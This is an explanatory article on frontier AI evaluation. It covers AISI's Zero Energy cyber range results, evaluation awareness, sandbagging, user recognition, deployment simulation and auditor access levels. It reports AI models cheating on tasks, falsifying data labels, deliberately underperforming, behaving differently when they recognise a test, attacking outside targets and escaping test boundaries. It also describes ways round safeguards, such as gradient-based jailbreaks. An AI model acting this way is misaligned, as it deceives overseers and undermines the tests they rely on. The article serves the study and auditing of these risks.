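AISI tries to test a skill closer to the real danger with its cyber ranges. A range is a simulated network in which an agent has to plan and carry out a whole attack, and recover when a step fails. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. On December 1, AISI published results for a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026).

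Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The designers had planted a weak route for the models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. This improves construct validity, because attackers on a real company's network have no guarantee that a workable route exists.

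AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares attacking a network with building one. A human baseline would require skilled people to attack the same network from the same starting point.

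Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with any success rate above about 78%, by the method used above for the 500 refusals. Even so, luck can't plausibly explain the gap between two models that solved every completed run and one that never succeeded. Mixed results from so few runs are much less informative. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, one version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs and a later version in six of ten. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

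The larger statistical limitation is that all the runs used one network, Zero Energy. They give a good estimate of how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can break into that network, but AISI has a sample of only one for estimating how often it could break into networks of this kind.

AISI also stated several conditions that affect what the result means:

- The models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. For GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI used a pre-release version.
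- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped detection or kept their access.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would begin.
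- The network was smaller than most corporate networks, and it had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

The setup error matters most for the claim that the models "broke in", because getting the first foothold is a large part of a real attack. AISI plans to separate the two stages in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

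Other conditions, such as the lack of internet access, may have held the models back, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of their ability on this network, where more time or better tools could only have made the successful attacks quicker or cheaper to run. It is less clearly true of real networks, where defenders might have stopped the same attack. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

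### From a capability to a risk

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework. Under the framework, a model can reach that level in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI believes its results support the rating, and Zero Energy resembles the second route.

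Irregular, an outside security company, reached a more cautious view in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This may be compatible with the Zero Energy result, since much of the disagreement depends on what counts as "hardened". Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, but it had no active defenders and the models began with extra access, so Irregular might not count it as fully hardened.

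Irregular also tested how well models evade detection, a skill that Zero Energy gave little weight to because no one was watching. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on these tests, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, so the improvement between the two models may be smaller on a defended network than AISI's results suggest. But GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% on Irregular's individual network-attack challenges and never solved Zero Energy, so success on short tasks was a poor guide to whether a model could put together a whole attack.

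OpenAI's rating seems reasonable despite these doubts, because the company applied a cautious standard. After early tests of Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and Zero Energy makes that level harder to rule out. A claim that the model can break into a typical company would need more evidence, including tests on several networks with defenders at work.

A capability also becomes a risk only if someone can use it. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. That probably overstates the danger, since OpenAI monitors activity across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.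 A full attack also takes many steps, and a refusal at any of them could stop it.

The price of a run also affects the risk. At $168 each, $10,000 buys 59 runs. If a better-defended network cut the success rate to 5% per run, an attacker making 59 independent runs would still have a 95% chance of getting in at least once, provided that nobody noticed the failures and responded. The estimate therefore depends heavily on active defence, which Zero Energy didn't measure.

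PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved. The incident is some evidence from outside the laboratory that AI systems can cause real breaches, but a single case can't show how often they would succeed.

In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), the NCSC told all organisations, without waiting for better estimates, that frontier models had changed their "risk calculus". A company can sensibly strengthen its defences on this evidence, because the precaution is useful even if Zero Energy overstates the threat. An auditor who certifies the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra as safe or dangerous also needs evidence about its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions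 behind their conclusions, and that the conclusions lapse when those assumptions fail. A change to OpenAI's filters could invalidate a conclusion about the public product, but AISI's finding about the unprotected model would still stand.

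## Testing models that can tell they are being tested

It hardly mattered whether GPT-6.2 Astra could tell that the Zero Energy network was artificial, because breaking into it demonstrated the skill either way. Whether a model recognizes a test matters much more when the model behaves well. An agent that finds a password it has no permission to use and leaves it alone may do the same in real use, or may do so only when its surroundings look like a test, and the transcript can look the same in both cases.

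Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The term does not imply consciousness. A model that recognises a test may carry on as usual, or it may become more careful or more careless. Sandbagging is a separate problem in which a model conceals an ability by deliberately doing badly.

Evaluation awareness has already kept some test results from being published. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results from scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail and other crimes, because Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. The company said it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). An outside evaluator has since declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

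### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the output would go to a user or to someone scoring it. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months.

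The AUROC scores measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked directly. In an ordinary test nobody asks, and the model may never consider the question, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on awareness in ordinary tests. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Models from every developer also rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use, so the choice of real transcripts can change which model seems most aware.

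Evaluators can instead count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. Anthropic has built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. According to Roborhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), the tool found suspicion of a test on 26% of problems in a version of the SWE-Bench programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real sessions. None of this suspicion appeared in the visible reasoning.

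### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers try to alter that recognition while keeping the task the same. One technique, steering, suppresses the internal activity that accompanies recognition. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentions of a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that similar steering made Claude Mythos Preview more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Some of the good behaviour in the original tests therefore seems to have depended on recognition, though steering may also disturb a model in other ways.

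Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed mentions of a test in the reasoning of open-weight models. This changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all.

A model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it recognises the test. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its performance substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions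 having opposite effects. For example, an agent that mistakes a blocked command for a test of persistence may try to get round the block when the evaluator wanted it to stop.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of ability. This is a correlation, so the type of request might explain part of the difference.

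The newest models may be more sensitive to a plain announcement that they are being tested. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. The sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't clearly conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

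### How far to discount a good result

When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

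Astra's mentions of being tested would alone justify only slightly less confidence in the result. If Astra mentioned a test in 41% of the 10,000 runs and behaved well in all of those, the 17 falsifications would come from the other 5,900 runs, a rate of 0.29%, which is still tiny. Apollo's caution makes more sense if the model also recognised tests without saying so. If it recognised 99% of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, the rate in the remaining 100 would be 17%. Apollo couldn't tell which rate was closer to the truth.

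The same difficulty arises when a developer trains a model to behave better. According to Longterm Wiki, training OpenAI's o3 against covert actions cut their rate from 13% to 0.4%, while the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The increase in mentions is far too small to explain the improvement, but an increase in how often the model recognized tests without mentioning them could explain it.

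### Deliberate underperformance

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. If a model concealed such an ability, its developer might release it without those safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that a malicious developer could train a model to conceal abilities. Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web research benchmark and its answers no longer fairly measured its research skill.

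A low score is poor evidence of sandbagging, because weak elicitation or a real lack of ability would also produce one. Psychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be exaggerating memory loss, and sometimes give them a forced-choice test, on which someone who knows nothing should score near chance. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would get about 25 right, and would score 10 or below less than once in a thousand tests. A patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

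*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models after telling them to do badly. The check missed the underperformance because the models' wrong answers followed a different pattern from a person's. The paper also mentions earlier work that recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise inside a model, which requires access to its weights.

To measure how well such methods work, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to identify which ones underperformed under certain conditions. The red team could also add harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that might cause false alarms.

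OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag covertly and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model doing so. Because Astra was following instructions, this is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that Astra sandbags on safety tasks, according to the news site Transformer.

### When the model recognises the tester

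Models can also respond to who is asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed only the user's identity. They added a name, an email address and a professional background to the information Claude receives when it works as a coding assistant. The 280 identities formed four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the US public.

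For each identity, Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other answers and responded to borderline harmful requests. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the grading and Sonnet 5 for the rest, with about 100 items per task.

The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems, than with ordinary users. It also graded answers lower, by 0.11 points out of 10, and more often reasoned before answering. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an employer's name alone had some effect.

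A few individuals had much larger effects. When the user was identified as the researcher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confidence in the predicted behaviour fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. The team then tried this identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

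Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of transcripts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that recognition of the user is "no longer visible" in newer models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception in the study, mentioning the user's identity in 63% of transcripts.

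The study mostly measured what models say about themselves and how they grade, so larger effects on consequential work are possible but unproven. But an auditor may still change the result by logging in with a work email address. Auditors could measure this effect by running part of the test under ordinary identities.

### More realistic tests

Evaluators can remove obvious giveaways, such as made-up company names, but it is hard to simulate a whole working environment without mistakes. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation, and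 it sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation.

If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, these runs are weaker evidence of danger to real systems. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage while treating the task as an exercise.

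Another proposal, from Cam (2026) in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, is to filter descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods out of training data so that models have less to recognise. Cam acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition so far. Filtering also wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test by noticing an error in the simulation.

### Tests built from real use

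OpenAI tests a new model by replaying past conversations and having the model write the next reply, a method it calls deployment simulation. The prompts come from real users, so they contain few signs of a test. *Predicting LLM safety before release* reports OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, which looked at types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts.

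Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files and other systems that change as they work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks, with another model inventing the tools' responses. A judge model shown a simulated and a real transcript side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was 57%, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

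The replayed conversations contain earlier replies that the new model didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warn that the test could be less valid if a model can notice these replies and change its behavior in response.

Even 54,218 tasks are too few to reveal a disaster that happens once in a million, and OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks.

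Outside auditors usually don't have access to the developer's conversations with users. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats, which OpenAI found to be a rough but useful substitute even though it is two to three years out of date. Predictions based on it were worst for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where auditors probably need the most help.

### Sampling models after release

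Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors can't rely on test environments alone. He told Krywko that they need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Auditors who sample real interactions don't have to build convincing imitations of them, and they also see uses that no evaluator thought of.

Steinhardt replied that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". This is a strong objection to relying on samples when deciding whether to release a model, since a new kind of harm can be sampled only after someone has suffered it. The objection is weaker when samples are used to check earlier tests. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tests and 1% of sampled interactions, the auditor knows that the tests were misleading and can look for the reason. Releasing the model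 only to a small group would provide such samples while exposing fewer people to the risk.

Sampling a model's real use has practical limits too. It has to protect users' privacy, and a reviewer may be unable to tell a careless error from deliberate underperformance. The model might also recognise that it is being observed.

### Examining internal activity

With access to a model's internals, researchers can look for signs that it recognizes a test even when its output doesn't mention it. A common tool is a probe, a simple program that learns to classify patterns of internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with AUROC above 0.7. But a probe might be detecting differences in formatting, such as how tidy the prompts are, rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

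Researchers can check these methods on a model with a known habit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes about kinds of data) to its Python code in tests but not in real use. The hints are harmless and easy to count, so researchers can see whether the model has treated a task as a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention one. Steering the model towards real use made it add the hints less often. A deliberately trained habit may be easier to find and suppress than one that arises by accident.

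Anthropic now includes internal activity in its own audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it used one model to examine each audit transcript with tools for reading internal activity, and another to judge whether recognition of a test had shaped a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the second model found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how these choices changed or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit made Mythos 5.2 look safer or more dangerous than it is.

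## What auditors may see and how much confidence it supports

Anthropic could study the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 because it owns the model. An outside auditor needs the developer's permission to do the same, and developers have usually permitted much less. The access an auditor gets determines which claims it can check and which it has to take on trust.

### Kinds of access

Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 sources of information that a company could give an auditor access to, from a model's weights to casual conversations with staff. The table groups the main ones and applies them to the example of a developer that says its chatbot gives novices no material help with biological weapons.

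| Access | A claim it can check | A claim it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The chatbot refuses a particular set of dangerous requests | The model would refuse them without its filter |
| Special interface, with a filter the auditor can switch off | The model itself refuses | The model lacks the knowledge it refuses to share |
| Model without safeguards | Novices get little help even when nothing refuses them | The public version's safeguards work |
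| Weights and internals | A little further training doesn't bring out a hidden ability | The company has no other, more dangerous model |
| Training records | The developer removed certain papers from the training data | The model didn't learn the same facts elsewhere |
| Staff interviews | Staff know the release rules and feel free to object | The safeguards work |
| Governance papers | The company set its danger threshold before it saw the results | Staff follow the written rules in practice |

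The time auditors have matters as much as their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With several weeks, evaluators can repair a faulty test or repeat a surprising result, so they are less likely to miss a danger or to report one that isn't there.

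### Why querying a model is not enough

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access adds the weights, all the internal activity and the ability to train the model further. In January 2024, most outside audits of the leading private models relied on black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first detailed case against this practice.

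"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't try every input, so has to guess which ones matter. If someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, the auditor will probably never type that phrase. The auditor also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

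White-box access lets an auditor rely less on guesswork. The auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would affect the chance of a given output. A program can use these to alter a refused request step by step until the model complies. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen examples, to see whether a dormant ability appears. But an auditor can't learn from the weights how the company tested the model or chose its data, so Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and internal test results.

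*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The auditor tests the actual system, needs no theory of how it works inside, and poses less risk than one with deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong now that many models can recognise a test. The two positions are still compatible, because black-box access may be enough to check that a chatbot refuses ordinary requests but can't establish that the model is unable to help.

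Auditors' access has improved since 2024, though more for unfiltered models and internal information than for weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator of GPT-5 two to three weeks, and that the deepest access it offered was to a version without safety filters or refusal training. Grey-box and white-box access were still rare at the end of that year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and information about how they used these models internally. METR ran a second exercise from August to October. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, may see more.

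### The four assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. The middle level, for a release with a large jump in ability, combines grey-box access with substantial information. The highest, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result, combines white-box access with comprehensive information. They designed the levels partly to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice calls for but doesn't define.

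Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels grade an audit's conclusion, taking into account the auditor's time and methods as well as its access. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What it still takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chains of thought, switchable filters, some internal papers | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
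| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, decision records, interviews across departments | That the parts it didn't sample resemble those it did, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, all relevant staff and records, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
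| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor runs its own tests of one system and interviews a few key people. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but can't tell whether staff do what the company's documents describe. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level. They concede that some other industries wouldn't call such work an audit.

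A level 2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for sandbagging and traces a release decision through the records. It also checks that the model the public uses is the one it examined. These checks should expose careless work and selective reporting of good results, but they would probably not catch a company that hid a whole training run.

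At level 3, the auditor may examine anything and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor can also use compute accounting, which compares the work done by the company's chips with the training runs the company has declared. A large gap could point to a hidden model. At level 4, auditors assume that the company will take every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control, and think governments might need it to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering.

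Brundage and colleagues consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. Compute accounting is technically hard, and according to Charnock and colleagues, the cryptographic tools for checking a model without revealing its secrets are still too inefficient for large computations. The necessary institutions are also missing. Level 3 needs several accredited auditors on long contracts and an oversight body that can inspect their work, and level 4 probably needs governments to take part. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. For now, they recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

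A high level means an auditor can be very confident in its conclusions, even if it concludes that the company's safeguards are poor. The levels also describe what goes into an audit more than how well the auditor works. A team with level 2 access could still choose bad prompts and miss a dangerous ability, so readers need to know who did the testing and how.

### Grading a hypothetical audit

Suppose an auditor spends twelve weeks on the claim about novices and biological weapons. The developer provides the chatbot, a version without safeguards and some readings of the model's internal activity. The auditor picks five of the developer's 20 biological tests and runs them again. It reads the release records and interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product. The developer also states in a letter that the public chatbot uses the model under audit. The auditor can grade this evidence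 as follows:

1. Twelve weeks would suit a long level 1 audit or a short level 2 audit, so the duration doesn't settle the matter.
2. The auditor can remove the safeguards and see some of the model's internal activity, as at level 2. It has no access to the weights, which rules out level 3.
3. It repeated a quarter of the tests and chose them itself, which also fits level 2. If the developer had chosen them, the auditor would have learned little about the other 15.
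4. The interviews and release records meet the level 2 standard for examining how the company makes decisions.
5. Only the letter connects the audited model to the public chatbot. Accepting the company's word on this point belongs to level 1.

The levels describe typical audits and don't set a threshold for mixed cases. A cautious auditor would claim level 2 for its finding about the model it tested and level 1 for its finding about the public chatbot. It could raise the second finding to level 2 by sending the same prompts to both and comparing the statistical pattern of the answers. It would still have no evidence about the company's other models.

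### When a conclusion should expire

The finding could become outdated the day after the auditor signed it, so Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the system. They also want it to define which changes require a new review. In the example, loosening a filter or adding a web search tool might suspend the certificate, but changing the colour scheme would not.

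How often auditors check something should depend on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and reviewing training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur. Automated monitoring would cover the behaviour of the public system, which can change at any time. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies update their products far more often, and experts haven't agreed on how large a change has to be before it matters.

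A badly chosen reporting trigger can let a gradual decline go unreported. Suppose the audited chatbot refused 98% of dangerous requests, and the company must report any update that lowers the rate by two percentage points or more. Five updates that each lower it by 1.5 points would take it down to 90.5% without a report. Comparing each update with the audited version, instead of the previous one, would catch the decline at the second update. An audit's conclusion can also become outdated while the product stays the same, if someone publishes a new way around the safeguards. Giving the conclusion a fixed end date offers some protection against changes that nobody reports.

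### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers have reason to fear that deeper access will expose their models to theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to rate how much each kind of access would help someone steal, copy or misuse a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert did the work for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

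Hurel and colleagues rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor. But auditors need this permission to test whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability. Ordinary queries were rated among the least dangerous, though a rival could still use a model's answers to train a copy. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and companies have disclosed few incidents that could confirm them.

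For the most sensitive documents, a company can have auditors read them on its premises or on a laptop it issues and monitors. It can also restrict material to a few members of the audit team under a confidentiality agreement, as companies do when they negotiate a merger. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators accounts that provide only the access their task requires and expire automatically, since attackers can exploit forgotten accounts.

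A controlled interface can let the auditor experiment with the model on the developer's servers without copying the weights. For example, the auditor might have the server fine-tune the model and return the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and it permits all the attacks and internal analysis they list for full white-box access. It isn't perfectly secure, because even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design.

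Technical verification could reduce how much auditors and developers need to trust each other. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, can run the auditor's test on the developer's model while hiding each party's secrets from the other. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Some security measures could weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft, but Brundage and colleagues want to stop the company from observing the tests, because it could train its next model to pass them. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by offering not to retain GPT-5 evaluators' data, on request and where technically feasible. Another option is to log who connected and how much they used the model, but not what they asked.

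### When the auditor is the weak point

An auditor that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own in August.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An app the researcher had built with AI coding tools had a flaw that silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for the key it used to reach a developer's models, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its tests normally use models heavily and produce many spurious errors. The developer had also donated the credits, so METR received no bill and could not set a spending limit. The key gave access only to public models.

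In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to deceive its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally left unpublished results, including some sensitive model output, accessible through its public transcript viewer. METR switched off the viewer's query tool during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the fault. An independent security researcher then found and reported the fault. The attackers had probed the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they got through.

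METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident, and an outside security firm confirmed its findings about the first. But the March theft happened in the same month that METR was examining internal models from four leading developers, and a more serious breach could have harmed all four. METR has since moved its public services onto separate systems, hired a security lead and added spending alerts.

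Auditors also have to contain the models they test. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two outside partners. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing an evaluator's security before giving it access. This is sensible, though the cost would burden small organisations most.

### A narrower role for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, expects less from outsiders than Brundage and colleagues do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives them three functions:

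- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might repeat a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold, or ask whether a quiz about pathogens really measures the ability to make a weapon. It might also examine whether the evidence justifies the decision to release.
- Robustness means testing the model with methods the assessor has chosen, including attempts to break its safeguards.
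- Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff, such as biologists who can design a test that the company couldn't design alone.

The Forum says that these assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, and its report does not cover wider auditing. It describes developers bringing in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. An assessor working on these terms could find a serious flaw in a biological test, but would have no remit to search for an undisclosed model or investigate whether managers had pressured the safety team. Supplementing internal work can also compromise an assessor's independence, because an expert who helped design a test is poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

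The Forum has practical reasons for caution. Developers know their systems better than outsiders do, and few outside organisations have the necessary skills. Repeating every test would be expensive, and some tests depend on equipment or techniques that a company can't safely share. These are good reasons to limit how much testing an auditor repeats, but they do less to justify letting the company choose what the auditor examines.

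The Forum would also give assessors only the minimum information necessary. This works well when both sides agree on a narrow question, such as whether a particular test was sound, because they can list the relevant documents in advance. But an auditor looking for something the company has concealed can't know beforehand which document will reveal it.

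## Evaluators working inside AI companies

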